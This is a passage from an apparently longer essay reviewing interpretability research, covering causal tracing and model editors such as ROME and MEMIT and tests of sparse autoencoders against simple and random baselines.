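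Disruption scores have further problems as evidence that people become attached to what they have invested in. Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and found that the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper falls sharply with career age. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) attributes such a pattern to older scientists' preference for familiar references. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that the index treats all fields as if they shared the same citation habits, and assumes that innovation means new papers displacing old ones. A veteran who improves an old idea and cites it properly would therefore look stagnant.

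Hill and colleagues usefully looked beyond citations to patents and share prices. Those outcomes suggest that the pivot penalty is partly a real loss in quality, at least in the short run, and not only a result of researchers citing people they know. But patents and share prices are of limited use for judging alignment research, where a method is valuable if it helps people make AI systems safer, and a valuable result may have no buyer. Comparing how well researchers do the same task before and after they change methods would be more informative.

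## Model editing after causal tracing failed to predict editing success

Model editing shows more about how researchers respond to negative evidence than citation counts do, because researchers tested the reasoning behind the method and later papers show what others did with the result. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer of a language model to edit with their method, ROME. Within a year, another group had found that tracing does not predict where edits succeed. Researchers have kept building and using editors of the same kind since then. The work began partly as alignment research, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, supported three of the four ROME researchers with an AI alignment grant.

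### From a traced fact to an edit

In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the subject's name in a prompt, then restores clean activations to see which ones recover the right answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle is located, and the noise cuts this to 0.001. If restoring the activations for one token at one layer raised it to, say, 0.47, they would have recovered about half of the lost probability.

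Causal tracing only roughly locates where a model carries a fact. Restoring a single feed-forward module seldom has much effect, so researchers usually restore a window of neighbouring layers together, often ten. When Hase and colleagues tried narrower windows, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

When Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the most effective single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention, which moves information between tokens, for only 1.6. When they froze the feed-forward modules in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that feed-forward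 modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the answer to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

ROME, a model editor, writes a new key and value into one weight matrix in a middle layer. The key is an average over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name. To move the Space Needle to Paris, for example, ROME uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked for the Space Needle's location, without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".

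The formula for the weight change comes from a least-squares problem. Let the columns of *K* be the keys that ordinary text produces, let those of *V* be the values they should retrieve, and let *C* = *KK*ᵀ. If *W* already fits these pairs as well as possible, then *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. ROME looks for the matrix *Ŵ* that fits them best while also satisfying *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*. Adding this constraint with a vector of multipliers Λ gives

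*ŴC* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

*C*⁻¹ shifts most of the edit's side effect onto keys that ordinary text seldom produces. Suppose a key has only two numbers, *k*\* is (1, 1), and *C* is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so ordinary text uses the first number much more heavily than the second. The edit moves the output for *k*\* by the whole gap between *v*\* and *Wk*\*. It moves the output for the key (1, 0) by a tenth of that gap and the output for (0, 1) by nine tenths.

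Meng and colleagues chose to edit a middle layer because they reasoned that a model stores a fact at the layer where restoring activations brings the fact back, and that the place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They checked the second idea by editing GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. Edits carried over best to reworded questions when made at the last token of the subject's name, with a peak at layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing map. They also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. On a combined score for making the edit, generalising it and leaving similar subjects unchanged, ROME got 89.2 out of 100 and the better of two fine-tuning baselines got 66.9. Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

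### The test on individual facts

The tracing map and the editing results were both averages over many facts. Two averages can peak at similar layers even if the strength of the trace for any particular fact is unrelated to how well an edit works. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing results fact by fact.

They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it could already complete correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT can edit successfully. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and then ran ROME separately at nine different layers. They scored each edit as

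(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit worked completely.

Facts with a strong trace at a layer were generally no easier to edit there, though they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

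Although the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, there was little variance to explain. The average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so the figure probably reflects little more than the last layer being a bad place to edit. They also scored edits on reworded prompts, where results varied more, which addresses the objection that tracing couldn't predict success when almost every edit succeeded. On those prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points, still too little to be much help in choosing a layer.

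The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a different method of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in only a few layers, where a link between tracing and editing success should have been easiest to see.

### Attempts to restore the link

Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong test, since the place that stores the old fact might matter more for erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task that resemble tracing more closely, using four editors (ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five). The table uses their example of the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, across the four editors, from adding tracing results to the choice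 of layer.

| Task | What the edit must do | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer it gave when the name was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the name is noisy | 3.2 |

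Fact forcing copies the tracing procedure almost exactly, but it has no practical use because it edits a model to answer questions about noise. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than choosing a layer by tracing. The result for erasure matters more for safety, because people who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might hope to locate it by tracing first. The experiments covered only short factual statements in English and fairly small models, so results for larger models could differ.

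Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough addition almost anywhere might change the answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this explanation for others to test. It resembles the conjecture that any middle layer can store any fact, so the experiment's results fit that conjecture better than they fit the tracing map. But if an edit works at almost any layer, there is no reason to trace each fact before editing it.

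*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also credits causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME edits work better on average than at other tokens. The paper interprets its results to mean that tracing shows where a model carries information, which is a separate question from where an edit can change the answer.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is

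Meng and colleagues had also argued that inserting a fact successfully, so that it generalised and left other facts unchanged, would demonstrate a detailed understanding of how the model stores facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this kind of argument on a different behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B.

That model has 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. An earlier method used linear probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch first tried the same intervention on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The heads picked by the probes did far better, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

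But the size and direction of each shift came from the same activations as the choice of heads, so the random heads might have done badly only because their shifts were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and editing the chosen heads worked about as well as editing all the heads together. They then edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as editing all the heads. None of those five heads had scored highly on the probes.

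Their experiment involved neither facts nor feed-forward modules, so it does not directly refute the account of ROME, but the same reasoning applies. A successful edit is evidence of where a fact is stored only if the same edit would probably have failed elsewhere. In the GPT-J experiments, ROME averaged 99% at its default layer and over 96% at all but one of the others. If those scores were success rates of 99% and 96%, a successful edit would multiply the odds that the fact is at the edited layer by only about 1.03 (0.99/0.96).

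### What later researchers did with the result

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (October 2022), by the ROME researchers and a fifth colleague, introduced MEMIT, the largest early advance in this line of work. MEMIT spreads its updates over several layers and can make about 100 times as many edits as other approaches. It relied on causal tracing, but it came out three months before Hase and colleagues released their negative result, so the MEMIT researchers were not ignoring that result.

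Other researchers still chose layers by tracing after that. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies tracing to the words that express a relation and uses the results to choose the fifth layer. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), tracing gave the first layer of a two-layer toy model the higher score, so the experimenters edited that layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), a paper on detecting and undoing other people's edits, still describes ROME as a method that first finds the parameters responsible for a fact by causal tracing.

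Others stopped running causal tracing but kept layers that someone had already selected. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses MEMIT's preset layers for GPT-J, 3 to 8. Many researchers now get their presets from EasyEdit, a library that supports many editing methods and models (*EasyEdit*, 2023). *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, uses the library's default layer for ROME, "eliminating the need for causal tracing".

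Using a default layer is roughly what Hase and colleagues recommended, whether or not people do it for that reason. They found that ROME's default layer works well, and their results are evidence against choosing a layer by tracing. The best way to choose a layer for a new model is to try several and keep the one that works. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) comes close to this. It reports how well editing with ROME worked in several parts of Mamba, whose architecture differs from GPT's.

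Some papers that bear directly on the tracing result do not discuss it. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses causal tracing to help choose where to edit, but cites the Hase paper only once, in a list of works on knowledge editing, and does not mention its findings. Two prominent critiques of model editing from 2025 do not cite the Hase paper at all. One is about how people score edits, so the omission is understandable. It is more surprising in the other, which questions the foundations of locating a fact and then editing it.

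These papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is. They resemble the psychology papers that kept citing a finding without mentioning that it had failed to replicate. In both cases, many researchers may not have known about the negative result, or may have thought it irrelevant to their work.

### Failures in more realistic tests

Model editing would have other problems even if tracing had worked perfectly. The first to become clear was that edits interfere with one another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, inserted facts one at a time into the same copy of GPT-J. As MEMIT's edits accumulated, the model made more and more mistakes about similar subjects. ROME's edits kept succeeding until the model collapsed. MEMIT forgot about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

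*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises how editing success is scored. It introduces a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and uses six editors to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers. The editors succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual scoring, but averaged 38.5% when the edited model had to answer as it would for a real user.

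Yang and colleagues traced the gap to how researchers had evaluated edits. Researchers had commonly used teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it produced the next one, and had cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. With ROME on a Llama 3 model, this usual scoring gave 98.5%. Letting the model continue from its own words lowered the score to 96.7%, and having another language model judge the answers lowered it to 95.4%. Letting the edited model decide when to stop lowered it to 47.8%. For example, one edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st", which counted as correct, and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

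This shows that the old scores were misleading, but not all the edits were useless. Some models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, which is a different fault from failing to learn the name. ROME also compared reasonably well with a simple fine-tuning baseline when each edit started from a fresh model. On Llama 2, fine-tuning scored 61.1% and ROME 58.5%. On Llama 3, ROME scored 69.1% and fine-tuning 56.0%.

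The comparison changed when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, and the other editors together averaged about 3%. (The paper gives 9.3% for the others, but its table yields that figure only if fine-tuning is included.) Fine-tuning also did poorly on unrelated questions, of which the edited models answered only 0.4% to 20% correctly. MEMIT did better when it made all its edits at once, as its designers intended, but even the best result for 1,000 edits was below 30%.

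Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticised the foundations of model editing in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They worried that an editor might merely link a name to a word without changing what the model takes to be true. They used nine recent editors to insert claims such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then had the edited models complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one version of CounterFact, a Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time for prompts without "not" and 69.4% for the negated ones. They also inserted negated statements, such as that her mother tongue is *not* English. Models edited this way still usually gave the negated word as the answer.

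Liu, Xu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of ordinary ones. Their main tables also include no unedited models, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from editing and how much from language models being bad at completing negated sentences.

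Their other test avoids this problem by asking the model whether the new fact is true or false. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but called only 37.3% of the same facts true. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so in most cases the model seems to have learned to complete the sentence while still rejecting the fact. This matters if the purpose of editing is to change what a model will act on. An edit that replaces the name of a dangerous chemical in one sentence may leave the model able to use what it knows about that chemical in many others.

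### How far editing can do without tracing

The strongest defence of the editors is mathematical. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that ROME and MEMIT are two ways of pursuing the same pair of goals: keep the old outputs for ordinary keys and produce the new outputs for edited ones. ROME insists on the new output exactly. MEMIT only asks for a close fit, which lets it handle many edits at once. If *K*₀ holds the ordinary keys and *K*₁ and *V*₁ hold the edited keys and their new values, MEMIT minimises

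λ‖*ŴK*₀ − *WK*₀‖² + ‖*ŴK*₁ − *V*₁‖²,

where λ sets how much weight to give to preserving old knowledge. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*V*₁ − *WK*₁)*K*₁ᵀ(λ*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

An edit to *W* can succeed even if the model did not store the old fact there, provided that the edited subjects produce recognisable keys at that layer and a change in the layer's output can still alter the answer.

Later researchers tried to improve the same framework. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each weight change to directions that the keys of preserved knowledge do not use, so that the change multiplied by *K*₀ is close to zero. They also found that forgetting falls sharply if the editor treats its earlier edits as knowledge to preserve. Liu, Xu and colleagues added this second idea to the other editors before testing them. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, MEMIT still gave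 exactly the right new answer to 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact prompts on Llama 3. MEMIT had failed almost completely after 1,000 edits in an earlier test, but that test made the edits one at a time, used questions that were harder to pass, and did not include AlphaEdit. Other researchers were still checking AlphaEdit's results in June 2026, when they released *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

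There is also some evidence that locating facts more carefully can help. *Relation Also Knows* addresses a fault in ROME. After an edit that made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, GPT-2 XL also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua. Liu, Liu and colleagues put the noise on the words for the relation ("is a native speaker of") and found that the last of these words accounted for most of the effect. Their editor works at that word, in a later layer, and after the edit the model still gave Messi's club as Barcelona.

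On GPT-2 XL, the new editor preserved 78.5% of other facts about the edited subject, compared with 41.1% for ROME. But its edits succeeded less often on reworded prompts (71.5%, compared with 96.4%), and the edited models wrote less fluently. Averaged over four measures, it scored about one point higher than ROME on GPT-2 XL and one point lower on GPT-J. Whether it is an improvement depends on which mistakes matter more to the user.

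Tracing also probably does not deserve the credit. These models process text from left to right, so when ROME edits at the end of Messi's name, the model has not yet reached the question about him. The edit therefore cannot depend on whether the question concerns his language or his club. Somebody who knew this could have predicted, without tracing anything, that editing at a later word would leave other facts about him unchanged. A better test would use Hase and colleagues' method to check whether the facts with the strongest traces at the relation are also the easiest to edit there.

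### Whether the line is degenerating

By Lakatos's criteria, whether the causal tracing programme is degenerating depends on what belongs to its hard core. Suppose the core is the claim that models store each fact in a place that tracing can find, and that this is the place to edit. The programme then made a clear prediction about edit success, which failed. Saying afterwards that an edit can override other layers accommodates the result, but has not yet led to a confirmed new prediction. The work on relations did predict something new, which counts in the programme's favour, though the prediction did not need the core. Causal tracing has therefore been degenerating since 2023 as a guide to where to edit.

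If the core is only the claim that a small change to a model's weights can replace one fact without altering the rest, then tracing is part of the protective belt, and researchers could drop it without giving up anything essential. Defined this way, the programme has a better record. MEMIT greatly increased the number of edits that could be made to a model, and AlphaEdit addressed forgetting with an idea later used with other editors.

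Most of those gains, however, were on the programme's own benchmarks, and a tool should also sometimes beat the best simple method at an outside task. In ordinary question answering, the editing methods had no consistent advantage over fine-tuning for single edits and did much worse over long sequences. Putting the new fact in the prompt is even simpler than fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison and conceded that these might do better. Prompting cannot remove knowledge from a model's weights, so editing could still be the better tool for erasing dangerous information, but success at inserting false facts about landmarks is little evidence of that. The editing programme was not clearly degenerating in 2025, but it will be if new methods keep improving mainly on tests that allow teacher forcing and cut off the answer.

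Sunk costs explain less of this history than expected. If past investment had kept the tracing account alive, its inventors should have defended it most stubbornly. But Hase and colleagues thank two of the four, Meng and Bau, for helpful discussions of both the methods and the conclusions. The ROME paper had described the editor as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Many of the later papers that relied on tracing came from other groups with no obvious stake in the original claim. People who built on the editors also published their faults. Gupta and Anumanchipalli, for example, worked on both the paper about forgetting and the one that defends the mathematics.

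Usefulness and convenience account for most of the rest. ROME makes edits that pass the standard tests, the code is free, and a default layer works about as well as any. A newcomer would have good reason to use EasyEdit today even if nobody had ever worked on causal tracing. Sunk costs may still matter in particular laboratories, some of which have produced several editors and would lose considerable standing if the approach failed. A reader cannot tell from the papers alone whether such a laboratory continues because of sunk costs or because it sincerely expects the next editor to work.

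The habit of running a new trace to choose a layer is harder to defend, because abandoning it appears to save time. On a single graphics processor, Hase and colleagues took about twelve hours to trace their 652 facts and about eight hours to edit all of them at eight different layers, which shows directly where edits work.

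## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simple and random baselines

Hase and colleagues could check causal tracing fact by fact because it implied where edits should succeed. Researchers don't know the correct features for an SAE to find in a language model, so they have instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, trained them on models that have learned nothing, and tested them on artificial data with a known structure.

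### What the training objective leaves out

An SAE's training objective combines reconstruction error with a penalty on feature activity. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Neither version measures how the model uses its activations. Researchers assume that a dictionary that reconstructs those activations accurately and sparsely will contain the concepts the model uses. They still rely on this assumption, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes each decoder direction as something one can interpret as a concept.

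The assumption can fail in a simple example. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" as perpendicular directions *a* and *e*, each of length 1. A text about a cat produces the activation *a*, and a text about an elephant produces *a* + *e*. A dictionary containing the two true directions needs a total activity of 2 to rebuild the elephant activation. A dictionary containing *a* and (*a* + *e*)/√2 also rebuilds both activations perfectly, but needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, for the elephant. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose "animal" latent is inactive whenever the animal is an elephant. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the known flaws of SAEs.

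### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a test on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe is dense: it uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up patterns that accompany harmful requests in the training data only by chance. A probe that can use only a few SAE latents is less able to do this. If those latents match real concepts, the probe should classify new kinds of request more accurately.

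The team trained probes on 4,046 requests to a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources. Some of the harmful requests were disguised, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful. The test requests used disguises absent from the training set. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

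The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new requests. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

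Part of the problem is that SAEs discard information. The team trained a dense probe on activations reconstructed by the original SAE. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the usual dense probe's on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on new ones, so the discarded information seems to matter more when the data change.

The team offered several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail. The dictionary may lack some of the right directions or have learned them badly. Its latents for the accidental patterns may also be just as good as those for the real ones. The team suspected a mixture of these and was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe at this task. The experiment therefore refutes a prediction about existing SAEs but doesn't show whether the fault lies in the hard core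 or the belt.

SAEs also deserve some credit for the dense probe's score, because the team had used them to clean its data. One of the best latents for separating the two groups was active on question marks, which appeared only in the harmless requests. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, and was not sure it would have noticed them with linear probes alone.

### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

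Harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players' names to spotting front-page headlines. The paper imagines a researcher who picks whichever of five standard kinds of classifier does best on validation data, and checks whether adding SAE probes to her options improves her final test score. This test is generous to a new method, which can raise the average score even if it is only occasionally the best.

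With plenty of balanced data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes still did not improve the average score. In a third condition, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data would be unreliable in that condition, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did not help.

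They also found that one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were in French. Someone who read only the latent's description would think it represented the concept of a living room, when it was closer to a detector for the English phrase.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier obtained a more favourable result, with SAE probes slightly outperforming ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They had recorded each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic method on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%,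 which means that more than half of the apparent wins were due to a weak baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight trend towards better probing scores in newer designs, but it was not statistically significant.

### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, for example by adding a latent's direction to them, so that its answer features a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. *AxBench* also tested how well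 each method detected the same concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four layers for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
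| SAE, using the latent whose published label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE. However, the linear probe was even worse than the SAE at steering, despite being one of the best methods for detection. A good result on one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on the other.

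The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the problem. The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAE's own latents, which should have favoured the SAE. Yet choosing a latent using 144 labelled examples, instead of relying on its description, closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the best method, though it did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labelling was at least partly to blame for the SAEs' poor results and suggested testing whether better labels would raise their scores.

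In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and used those latents to steer a Gemma 2 model. With tags from several of the forums, the SAE scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, and far better than Wu and colleagues had found for SAEs.

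This is an improvement, but it does not fully support the paper's subtitle, which says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Prompting is the simplest baseline, and it still did better. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's score came from the old set of concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the old ones, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

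The two experiments also tested different things. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then tested how well an SAE could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen let their procedure pick concepts for which the SAE had a good latent. Their result shows that some latents have the effects their labels describe, which is useful to someone studying a model. It is less useful to a safety team that needs to steer towards honesty, which may not be among the 50. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model and expect it to be less useful in production than in research.

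### Models that have learned nothing

SAEs might still find real concepts even if they lose to simpler tools. As evidence, supporters often point out that people can read and describe the latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this evidence is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights, which have no learned concepts to find.

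Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 100 latents sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent, and a language model then used the description to judge which marked words had activated it. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially when the models were large. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

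A random model's activations still carry information about the current word. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday", which is very easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about days of the week. For this reason, Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but not in those of the random models. So SAEs do pick up something that models learn in training, but it has little effect on the usual interpretability score.

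### Known features and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations so that the true features would be known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct level of sparsity.

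In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good reconstruction. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. This pattern is worrying because a safety researcher may care most about rare features, such as a model's plan to deceive someone.

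When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. The features were therefore recoverable, but the other designs missed them. Artificial data can mislead, however. TopK's advantage disappeared when the team moved to real language models. The artificial features also occurred independently, whereas absorption arises when concepts occur together, so the test could not show whether the Matryoshka design reduces absorption, which is one of its main attractions.

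For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they had restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, so the SAE could learn when to use each latent but not what it stood for. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of a small Gemma 2 model. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent (chance is 0.5). Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

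| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The most damaging result is from probing, where the random encoder kept about 60% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With 73,728 latents in the dictionary, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Finding a latent that predicts sentiment fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned a sentiment feature.

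The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. It quotes the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. The one that matched fully trained SAEs on editing was clearly worse at probing. Across 30 comparisons on three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

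The baseline that matched trained autoencoders on editing was also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These decoders therefore had plenty of room to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.681, which supports the paper's argument better. But fixing the decoder completely lowered it to 0.554, so what a latent stands for does matter for editing, at least in this layer.

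Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the whole approach. Anyone who defends a dictionary by citing its reconstruction or its readable latents now needs to show that the dictionary beats these baselines by a clear margin.

### The argument from discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept in *Position* that SAEs lost these comparisons, but argue that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, even though they are bad at acting on known ones. To detect harmful intent or steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher must first name the concept, and many methods work well once she has. If she doesn't know what to look for, an SAE gives her a long list of candidate concepts to search.

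Their best example is a study of news headlines, on which Movva also worked. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those latents. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the same procedure without an SAE, asking a language model directly, or older methods such as topic modelling. Raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

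Peng and colleagues explain why a flawed SAE can still be good for finding hypotheses. Suppose a latent for protest is active on only 60% of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to the hypothesis that protests matter. The researcher can then label all the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so the latent's mistakes do not affect the final result.

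Another of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied how a language model writes rhyming couplets. The model ended the first line with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model chose the rhyme before writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model.

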